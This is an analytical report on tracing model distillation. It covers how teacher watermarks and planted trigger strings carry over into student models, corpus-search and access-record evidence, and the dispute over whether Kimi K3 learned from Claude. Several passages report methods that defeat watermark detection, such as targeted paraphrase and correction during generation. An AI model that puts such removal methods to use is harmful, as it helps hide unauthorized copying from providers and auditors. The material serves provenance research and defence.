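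The trace gets much fainter as more preceding tokens determine the green list. Using more tokens makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out, but it also multiplies the number of preferences the student has to learn, and most of those come up too rarely in training. Pan and colleagues trained a Llama model on 200,000 answers from a marked teacher and tested a million tokens of its output at a time. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the p-value was below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. With two it was about 10⁻²³, and with three it was 0.14, too high to count as evidence of the mark.

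SynthID-Text's trace disappeared sooner. The evidence for it was overwhelming with one preceding token, but the p-value was 0.58 with two and 0.64 with three. A watermark can therefore be easy to find in a teacher's text but impossible to find in a student's, so a negative test is weak evidence that the student did not learn from that teacher. Pan and colleagues tested only the student's text, however, and a test of its weights might have found a trace.

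The strength of the trace also depends on the training method. Sander and colleagues found a much weaker trace when they trained a small add-on instead of all the weights, and a stronger one when they raised the learning rate or repeated the data more often. Detection also depends on which outputs the tester checks. For a student trained on marked English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ for its English output, but only between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² for its output in four other languages.

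### Why testers must remove repeated passages

The formula for z treats every token as a separate random draw, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair occurs. A text of 1,000 tokens with exactly 250 green ones has a z of 0. If one green pair is then added 60 more times, counting only its second token, the text has 310 green tokens among 1,060 and z rises to 3.2, even though all 60 extra green tokens come from a single random draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each sequence only once.

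A test on a student must also exclude sequences that appeared in the prompt, because the tester often prompts the student with marked text. The student may copy a phrase from that text, including green tokens from the teacher's watermark, even if it has never been trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues tested a clean model with such prompts. When they counted each sequence only once but didn't exclude those from the prompt, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, which would have led to a false accusation. When they also excluded sequences from the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a clean model.

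### Does the trace survive paraphrase and further training?

Further training weakens the trace but may not erase it. Sander and colleagues took a student model whose training text was 10 per cent marked and trained it further on text written by people. The p-value of the test for the mark rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. This means the z-score fell by about 30 per cent, so a tester could get back to the original p-value by examining about twice as much text.

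Deliberately removing the watermark works better. Pan and colleagues tried ordinary paraphrasing of the training text, paraphrasing aimed at the watermark, and a correction applied while the trained student generates text. The table gives the results for watermarks that depend on one preceding token, tested on 30,000 tokens. MT-Bench tests general assistant skills and is scored out of 10. The student scored 2.64 before it learned from the teacher.

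| Treatment | Green list, p-value | SynthID-Text, p-value | Green list, MT-Bench | SynthID-Text, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3.99 | 4.24 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Targeted paraphrase | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| Correction while writing | 0.012 | 0.044 | 4.02 | 4.12 |

Targeted paraphrasing hid the mark but destroyed most of what the student had gained from the teacher. The correction kept nearly all of that gain, so it is the more serious threat to watermarking. It seems to have left a weak trace of the green-list mark, although Pan and colleagues say that it removes the mark thoroughly. In their results, the green list's p-value fell from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000, as it would if a trace remained. If that trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a z of about 4.1, enough for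 detection.

A lab can also dilute a watermark unintentionally by training on text from several teachers. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from a teacher with a green-list watermark and one with SynthID-Text, both marks became harder to detect. The green list's p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁹, and SynthID-Text's from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. Adding more teachers with different keys, while keeping the total amount of text the same, weakened detection further and did not hurt the student's performance.

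### Marks designed to be learned

Ordinary watermarks pass to students by accident, and recent designs try to make this more reliable. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose which green tokens to favour by consulting a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. The change to the score of token t is proportional to

Δₜ = qₜ · (1[t is green] − L)

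where qₜ is the probability the proxy gives to that token, 1[t is green] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "happy" 60 per cent, "glad" 30 and "sorry" 10, and only "glad" is green. Then L is 0.3, and the changes are 0.21 for "glad", −0.18 for "happy" and −0.03 for "sorry". A green token with a probability of 0.001 would get almost no boost, whereas an ordinary watermark raises its score as much as any other green token's. The fingerprint thus concentrates on words that the student might plausibly adopt.

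In the hardest setting, the testers could see only the student's answers, had no record of its training text, and had used a Qwen proxy for a Llama student. Because the two models may split text into different tokens, the test used only positions where their token boundaries matched. The method detected 55 of 100 fingerprinted students without flagging any of 100 clean ones. An ordinary watermark that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about as much detected 24.

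The fingerprint greatly reduced the quality of the teacher's answers. The fingerprinted teacher solved 67 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while another team measured 88.76 per cent for the same model without a mark, though on a different version of the test. Few developers would accept such a loss for ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest marking only answers to requests that look like attempts to copy the model. The student would then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, which weakens the signal. But a large distillation campaign might not need so strong a fingerprint. Xu and colleagues' student saw answers to only 7,473 problems, whereas Sander and colleagues used a much gentler mark with 100,000 examples and saw no clear loss in the student's test scores.

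*TextSeal* (2026) also found that watermarked text can be as useful for training as unmarked text. A small Qwen model solved 81.0 per cent of its test problems after training on reasoning examples watermarked with TextSeal, and 78.8 per cent after training on an equal number watermarked with SynthID-Text. It also solved 78.8 per cent after training on unmarked text.

The strongest transfer came from a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their internal sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The method in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) favours green tokens in contexts that activate particular experts. The researchers trained two students from an ordinary Llama model, which has no experts, each on 40,000 passages from a different watermarked teacher. The detector flagged 79.2 and 81.1 per cent of the students' texts, compared with about 1.4 per cent for students of unmarked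 teachers. A false-positive rate that high rules out judging a single text, but in 100 texts a tester would expect about 80 hits from a student of a marked teacher and one or two from a student of an unmarked one. These results are for the easiest case, in which all the training text was marked.

Scores can also carry a mark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a student trained only on a teacher's numerical grades acquired a watermark that appeared in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more. A method like this could in principle expose the kind of grading that Anthropic alleges DeepSeek obtained from Claude, where there would be no text to watermark.

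### Planted strings

A developer can also plant a rare string in its outputs and later check whether a suspect model reproduces it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite a teacher model's reasoning so that a tenth of the examples contained a statement of the form "trigger = target". The tester gives the suspect model the trigger and looks for the target in its reply.

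With 20 queries, the test detected 99 to 100 per cent of the students that had learned from the marked text and flagged at most 2 per cent of the clean ones. With five queries, detection dropped to 55 per cent for one of the three student models. An ordinary green-list watermark went undetected in two of the students at 20 queries, because 20 answers contain far too little text for the statistics. Ma and colleagues also tested an older scheme that swaps words for chosen synonyms. At 20 queries it flagged nearly every clean student too, so its high detection rate was not evidence of copying.

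With the planted strings, the teacher's accuracy rose slightly, to 90.98 per cent, probably because the model that rewrote the reasoning corrected some mistakes. The strings remained detectable after paraphrasing and filtering, both of which made the student worse at mathematics.

However, Ma and colleagues assumed that the distiller did not know what had been planted. A statement that recurs in a tenth of a dataset isn't hard to notice, and paying customers might object to finding it in their answers. The strings were in the teacher's reasoning, which Claude and some other commercial models no longer show in full. A developer of such a model would have to plant them in summaries or final answers, which these experiments did not test.

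### Who could check the result?

Outsiders have to trust a developer's watermark test unless the developer publishes its key. Publishing the key lets them repeat the test, but it also lets rivals remove or forge the mark. Forgery may not require the key. *DITTO* (2025) describes how to make one model's text appear to carry another's watermark, which could lead to false accusations.

Outsiders might also suspect that the developer tried many keys on the suspect model and chose the one that gave the strongest result. Anyone who tried a million random keys on an innocent model would expect one of them to give a p-value of about one in a million. A developer could guard against this suspicion by depositing the key with an independent examiner before releasing any marked text. The examiner could then test the suspect model with the real key and with thousands of random ones, and repeat the test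 on models known not to have learned from the teacher. If only the real key gave a strong result, and only in the suspect model, outsiders would have good reason to believe the result without seeing the key.

A planted string is easier to demonstrate than a watermark, since a judge can type the trigger and read the reply. But the demonstration makes the string public, after which any lab can filter it out and any new model may learn it from news reports. A planted string needs the same proof of date as a watermark key. Its false-positive rate is also harder to calculate. A watermark's rate can be calculated from the randomness of its key, whereas a planted string's rate depends on how likely an unrelated model is to produce it, which the developer can only estimate by prompting other models.

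### Which labs mark their text?

Google's text watermark is the best-documented case. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). That October, Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported that the company had built it into the Gemini chatbots and believed this was the first large-scale use of a watermark for generated text. The developers compared user ratings for about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no noticeable difference. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. This documented use is in chatbots, but a lab distilling Gemini would more likely use the API.

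Anthropic followed in August 2026, prompted by the European Union's rules on labelling AI-generated content. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it commits to marking the output of every model it launches in the EU from 2 August. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, reports that the marks apply worldwide and that existing Claude models will get them later. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, reports that Anthropic had not yet released any detection tools when it announced the marking.

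It is not publicly known whether OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* suggested in August that the EU rules could push the company to watermark it.

According to Android Authority, Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate "the likelihood this was partly written by Claude." The mark is less reliable in short samples and weaker in factual passages. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that human writing, such as a press release, could also carry the mark if Claude had tidied or translated it. As such text spreads across the web, rival labs' crawlers will collect some of it, so a faint trace of Claude's watermark in another model will become weaker evidence of deliberate distillation.

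No lab appears to have publicly reported finding its watermark in a rival's model. The US Treasury Secretary has brought up watermarks in the dispute over Kimi K3, but Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims. Anthropic's announced watermark could not have supplied that evidence, because K3 was already available in July 2026, before the first Claude models with the mark, and a watermark cannot be added to text that a rival has already collected. Only an earlier, unannounced Anthropic watermark could have left a trace in K3.

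## What do training data and access records reveal?

Investigators can also check the student model's training data, which may contain the teacher's text, and the teacher's access records, which may show who collected it. Outsiders seldom have access to the training data or the records.

### Searching a training corpus

A training corpus of trillions of tokens is too big to scan for every question. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sorting, in advance, every string that runs from some point in the corpus to its end. If the corpus is "aabaca", the sorted list is a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Each of the four "a"s in the corpus begins one of these strings, and sorting puts those four strings next to each other. The program can therefore count a phrase by finding the first and last entries that begin with it. It can halve the list at each step, so finding each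 of these two entries in a list of a trillion takes about 40 steps.

Their index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took up about 10 terabytes, and one large machine built it in two days. The index can count a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to less than half the size of the text, but this made searches slower. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl collections from early 2025, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Searching most of the public web that labs draw on is therefore feasible.

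A phrase that is common in The Pile or C4, two of the indexed corpora, can't have started with ChatGPT, because both corpora predate it. Šekrst found that "as an AI language model" doesn't appear in The Pile, which suggests that this phrase spread with chatbots.

OLMoTrace, a tool for Ai2's OLMo models, starts from a model's answer instead of a chosen phrase (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. To select the most unusual ones, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges the overlaps, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. For an answer of average length, it searches 3.2 billion documents in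 about 4.5 seconds.

The team warns that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. In one example, OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and the tool found the line in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. Bilbo shouts it in the first *Hobbit* film, so OLMo could have learned it from any of the many pages that quote him.

Short matches also occur by chance. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with a version of The Pile from which they had removed overlapping texts. Half of the tokens in the documents still came after a run of at least six tokens that also occurred in The Pile. Finding "I'm sorry, but I can't" in a corpus is therefore almost no evidence of where a model learned to refuse.

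It helps to know which stage of training a match comes from. Post-training forms the assistant persona, so a rare refusal found in post-training data is a more likely source than the same words on a web page. This data makes up only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches for the largest OLMo 2 model, or about 0.03 per cent.

Exact search misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match into two shorter pieces, which occur in many documents. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Paraphrasing a teacher model's answers would cause the same problem. Searching for a trait also fails if the text doesn't express it in words. For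 example, the 1,000 filtered answers that taught OLMo to call itself Claude don't contain the word "Claude".

OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so Moonshot and Anthropic could each run such a tool on their own models. Outsiders can't do this for most leading labs' models, because those labs keep their data private. Outsiders can search Common Crawl for web pages that a lab could have collected, but they can't tell which pages the lab kept or what other data it bought or generated.

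### Who wrote the training text?

Documentation is the simplest way to establish who wrote a passage, since finding it in a corpus doesn't show its source. For example, Guha and colleagues name QwQ-32B as the teacher model for their reasoning examples. A useful record would give the exact model version, the date, the prompts, any system prompt and the service that supplied the answers, and it would stay attached to each example when developers merge datasets. Even a careful record can be wrong if the answers came through a reseller that substituted a cheaper model.

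Where there is no documentation, a lab can run a detector that estimates whether a model wrote the text, but these estimates can be wrong. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it six months later. In the company's tests, it caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. If models wrote 24 per cent of a set of pages, a detector with those error rates would flag more human pages than AI ones.

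Newer detectors are much better, but even a good one misses many AI-written pages in a large dataset. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones. If a lab ran it on a billion pages, 24 per cent of them AI-written, and deleted everything it flagged, about 93 per cent of the deleted pages would be AI-written. But 24 million AI-written pages would stay in the dataset, about 3 per cent of the remaining pages.

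Researchers who want only the overall share of AI text can correct for these errors. If f is the share of pages flagged, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches and b the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, the true share is

π = (f − b) / (s − b)

With the detector above, a sample with 10 per cent of its pages flagged would contain about 9.1 per cent AI text (0.08/0.88), and one with 2 per cent flagged would contain none. This is why Visokay and colleagues' uncorrected results showed substantially more AI text on the web before late 2022 than their corrected results did.

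Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate for August 2026 ranges from 22.9 to 24.4 per cent. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on just 10 per cent of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July. The gap may be partly because Visokay and colleagues included pages that a model had only edited.

The share of pages with signs of AI authorship also depends heavily on their age. Pew Research Center found such signs on 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same figure for new websites, using samples from the Internet Archive. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, this was the share fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025. Both teams used detectors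 from Pangram, so their results could share the same errors.

A lab that collects only recent pages will therefore take in much more AI text than one that trains on the whole archive. These estimates make incidental exposure plausible, but they don't show whether ChatGPT, Claude or Qwen wrote the pages, so they can't link any student model to a particular teacher.

### What Anthropic found in its records

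A provider can tell with certainty from its access records which of its models was the teacher, but identifying the customer is harder. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, the company told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

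In September, Anthropic published figures for five labs and accused two more without publishing figures for them. The daily rates below are simple averages that count May to July as 92 days.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
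| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | – |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | – |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers only two weeks, so its daily rate was more than three times as high. We also can't add Alibaba's June and September figures together. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, dates the activity in the June figure from 22 April to 5 June, which overlaps with the period covered by the September figure.

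The number of exchanges also can't be treated as the number of training examples, because Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges produced text that a lab could train on. In most of its exchanges over ten days in June, Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured. It also had Claude grade answers and write tasks. Alibaba used Claude to help build software for training its own models.

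### How Anthropic linked accounts to labs

In February, Anthropic said that it had matched internet addresses, request metadata (information attached to requests), and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their services. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and request metadata led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the activity fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

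Coordinated timing and shared payments show that one operator ran many accounts, but not who the operator was. Metadata that leads to named employees is much stronger evidence, if Anthropic matched it correctly. Switching quickly to a new model is weak evidence by itself, because any keen customer might do the same.

The September report says less about how Anthropic identified the labs, although it again claims high confidence. It describes one set of accounts used by Alibaba, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If several labs use the same reseller, linking an account to the reseller doesn't show which lab sent a particular request. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. SCSP points out that using such a service doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

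Anthropic's case against MiniMax relies on an inference about motive. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and concludes that the purpose was to collect conversations for training. This is plausible, but the selection could also have been an ordinary commercial choice, since people in China pay resellers for models they can't easily get, and they can get MiniMax's models directly.

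Anthropic published none of the logs, account details or metadata matches behind these attributions, so outsiders can't check them. Publishing these records could expose innocent customers and help distillers avoid detection, but an independent examiner could inspect them in private. SCSP takes its figures from the February and June disclosures and describes them as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these labs and uses the February findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

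The report's boldest claim is that Claude's reasoning helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Access records normally end when the answers leave Anthropic's servers, but some of these labs also used Claude for their engineering. According to the report, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Those conversations could show which data went into which run. Anthropic doesn't say whether it learned about Qwen's training this way, and it has published nothing that would let anyone confirm the claim.

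### The American advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew.

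The advisory lists the models and skills that it says DeepSeek and Moonshot copied, but doesn't explain how the agencies traced the requests to the two companies. It names twelve models from which it says DeepSeek distilled data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out later, so the original versions can't have been trained on their outputs. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, didn't come out until the end of September 2025, after the stated period. These errors make the list an unreliable guide to which models were distilled into which, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

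Five of the six companies the agencies named are also on Anthropic's list of seven. The agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and its competitors, so this overlap may not be independent confirmation. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs. China's commerce ministry rejects the American government's accusations as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

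### From collected text to an inherited trait

Even if all of Anthropic's attributions are right, they don't show that a particular habit in Qwen or GLM came from Claude. The lab might have used Claude's answers only to compare them with its own model's, filtered most of them out, or used them to train an experimental model that it never released. If it did train the released model on them, that model might already have had the habit. Anthropic says its own research achieved large gains in ability with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This suggests that the labs had enough text for such gains, but it doesn't show how they used it.

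A clear trace of Claude in a student model does not show that the student's lab ever had a Claude account. ATLAS attributed most of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude, and Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale. The attribution and the accusation support each other, since we would expect both if MiniMax trained on what it collected. But we would also expect both if MiniMax had used Claude mainly to write software and had picked up Claude's style from a public dataset.

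Anthropic cannot use its access records to identify labs that got Claude's outputs from a public dataset. When a research group generates answers with Claude and posts them online, Anthropic's records lead only to the research group. Any lab can then download the file, and Anthropic will have no record of the download. A model trained on the file may acquire a strong trace of Claude even if its developer never sent Claude a request.

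Access records are also harder to use for tracing when a lab buys transcripts from a reseller. The transcripts that SenseTime allegedly bought would appear in Anthropic's records as ordinary users' questions, without the repetitive prompts that Anthropic's detection looks for. The records would not show the alleged sale, which would have happened later and elsewhere. A reseller could also sell the same transcripts to several labs, and their models might then share traits even though none of those labs had copied another.

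Records of forwarded requests are easy to misread. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests forwarded from Moonshot's customers in ten days. Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly answered its customers with its own models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. In both cases Anthropic would have received real users' questions, but only Moonshot's customers would have read Claude's answers. It would be hard to tell how many of Claude's answers ended up in training without the labs' own records.

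### What disclosure would close the gap?

The most direct test would be to search a lab's training data for answers that the teacher's provider had logged. The method already exists, because Xu, Liu and colleagues use it to check whether test questions have leaked onto the web. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at every word, and calculate

η = strings found in the corpus / all strings

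A question counts as clean if η is below 20 per cent and as contaminated if it is at least 80 per cent. In one reading test, up to 40 per cent of the questions were contaminated. An independent auditor could compare 10,000 of Claude's logged answers with a lab's training data in the same way, without showing either company the other's text. The auditor could then repeat the search with answers that Claude had given to unrelated customers, who had never shared them, to find out how many matches occur by chance.

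Many matches would show that the text was in the training data, but not that it produced a particular trait. An auditor could test that only if the lab had also kept copies of the model from before and after it trained on the text. The auditor could then compare the two copies, as Rawat and colleagues do, or retrain the earlier one without the matching answers and see whether the trait still appears. Such retraining is feasible for post-training but very expensive for pretraining. The lab could hide data from the auditor, but it would risk being caught, because an auditor could repeat part of the training from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next.

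A provider can get some of the missing evidence without the other lab's cooperation. The US advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, mainly to make the responses less useful for training. If a provider gave each group of suspicious accounts its own watermark key, a trace of one key in a rival's model would connect that model to answers sent to that group. This would be much better evidence than a general resemblance to Claude, although the answers could still have passed through a reseller.

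The law requires developers to disclose much less than an audit would need. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027. In the official template, developers state whether they used AI-generated data and which models produced it. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish information about their training data, including whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI systems, organisations record where their data came from but do not have to publish the record.

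None of these rules requires a lab to let an independent auditor search its training data. The EU's question about AI-generated data covers only data that the developer generated or had others generate for it. A lab that bought logged conversations with a model could perhaps list them as third-party data without naming the model.

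## How strong is the evidence that Kimi K3 learned from Claude?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that the model has 2.8 trillion weights. In Moonshot's own tests, it mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a week, users had seen K3 call itself Claude, and the White House had accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic.

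| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses Moonshot and two other labs of distilling Claude |
| March | A survey finds that the earlier Kimi K2.5 often calls itself Claude |
| 1 July | Fable 5 comes out, according to a Moonshot employee |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 17 July | K3 calls itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers |
| 20 July | K3 calls itself Claude in none of 40 answers |
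| Probably 21 July | The US Treasury Secretary says that Chinese models contain American "watermarks" |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
| 27 July | China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusation |
| 8 and 10 September | US agencies, then Anthropic, publish further accusations |
| 30 September | OpenAI accuses Moonshot of distilling its models too |

The dispute involves four separate claims: that K3 was trained on text written by Claude, that Moonshot did this deliberately, that the text came from Fable, and that this training explains K3's ability. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others, though people often treat it as if it did. Web data can include Claude's text without anyone choosing it, and a lab can distil Claude for months and gain little.

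### How often did K3 call itself Claude?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked K3 about its identity and collected 48 answers. K3 called itself Claude in seven of them, or 15 per cent. For comparison, he also collected 48 answers each from a Qwen model and a GPT model, and neither called itself Claude.

Suppose that K3 and Qwen were equally likely to say "Claude". The seven claims could then have fallen anywhere among the 96 answers, and the probability that all seven would fall among K3's 48 is

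p = C(48, 7) / C(96, 7) = (48 · 47 · … · 42) / (96 · 95 · … · 90) ≈ 0.006

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Adding GPT's 48 answers to Qwen's lowers the figure to about 0.0003.

These p-values overstate the evidence because they are calculated as if every answer were independent. Most of K3's claims came from a single phrasing of the question. If all of them had, and we counted phrasings instead of answers, one phrasing would have produced the name with K3 and none would have with Qwen. The probability that the one phrasing would be K3's by chance is 1/2, however many phrasings Greenblatt used. With two such phrasings, the probability that both would be K3's is still almost 1/4.

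Counting phrasings is too strict if we only want to know whether K3 and Qwen differ on that one question. If each model answered it eight times, and K3 said "Claude" six times and Qwen never, the same test would give p = C(8, 6)/C(16, 6) = 28/8,008, or about 0.003. So K3 probably responded to at least one question differently from Qwen. But the 15 per cent is not a good estimate of how often K3 would call itself Claude in ordinary use, because a different mix of phrasings could have given a much higher or lower figure.

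In the July experiment that used the prompt "You are Claude", the researchers also tested what K3 called itself without that prompt. On 17 July, with no system prompt, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers to a direct question and Kimi in the other six. With "You are Kimi" in the system prompt, it still called itself Claude once in ten answers. When the researchers repeated the direct question on 20 July, K3 called itself Kimi all ten times, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers across four versions of the test.

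A drop from four in ten to none in ten would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time, and the 40 answers make chance even less likely. The researchers suspect Moonshot changed something on its servers. Any lab would want to fix such an embarrassing answer, whether it had distilled Claude or its model had only picked up the name from the web, so a fix would be weak evidence for either explanation.

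Claude itself may also have written some of these answers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. According to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), the requests went through 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore or Japan. But forwarding doesn't fit K3's other behaviour well. K3 accepted the name Claude only half the time when the system prompt assigned it, and its style in the same experiment was not especially close to Claude's. Testers can now rule out forwarding by running the published weights themselves, although Moonshot may have corrected the name before publishing them.

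### Is Qwen a fair comparison?

Comparing K3 with Qwen may not rule out the web as the reason K3 calls itself Claude. Some people who think K3 learned from Claude argue that it does, because Qwen must have been trained on much the same web pages and never called itself Claude. Their argument assumes that Qwen learned nothing from Claude except through the web. But for May to July, Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, Qwen's developer, as to Moonshot. If that is right, and Greenblatt tested a recent Qwen, the model he tested may have learned from more of Claude's text than K3 did.

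Qwen's score of zero is then better evidence that Alibaba had taught the model its own name. The name a model gives depends on this training as well as on what it has read, so a fair comparison would need models that have had similar amounts of this training. The comparison with the GPT model has the same problem, because OpenAI has had years to teach its models that they are ChatGPT. DeepSeek's model was reportedly the only other one in Greenblatt's study to claim to be Claude, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of distilling Claude as well. That fits the distillation explanation, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

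Earlier Kimi models provide better evidence. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, the August sweep of 190 models, treats a consistent wrong name as support for distillation, and nearly all the false identity claims from three Kimi K2 models were claims to be Claude. K3 therefore repeated a mistake that Moonshot's models had been making for months. A single odd answer from a new model could be an accident, but the same mistake across several models suggests a recurring cause in Moonshot's training data.

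### What do the dated identifiers add?

Greenblatt also used prefills, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer. K3 then produced identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which software uses to request one particular version of Claude. The last eight digits are a date, 1 November 2025. The experiments with filtered answers showed that a student model might come to call itself Claude because it has learned Claude's style, but a model can't work out an eight-digit date from style, so K3 must have seen the identifier somewhere.

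Greenblatt found that real Claude models don't give their own current identifiers in such tests. People who think K3 learned from Claude concluded that it hadn't learned the identifier from Claude's chat answers and had probably been trained on API records. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, says in its documentation that every API response includes a "model" field naming the version called. If a lab trained on whole saved responses without removing this field, the identifier would appear next to Claude's answers thousands of times in the training data. A conversation copied from a chat website would usually contain only the text.

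This is a reasonable explanation, but the identifiers are also public. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a documentation page for developers, lists them for current versions. The *Claude Model Catalog*, a file in a public software package, gives full dated identifiers for many older versions. Programmers also write them into code, much of which is online. K3 could have learned the identifier from any of these sources without being trained on API records.

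Claude models also sometimes state their current identifiers on Claude's chat website. In the thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user describes asking Claude there which model it was. It output the identifier "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", and when asked about Opus it output "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", the same string that K3 produced. The website's system prompt had probably supplied both. Transcripts of ordinary chats can therefore contain these identifiers.

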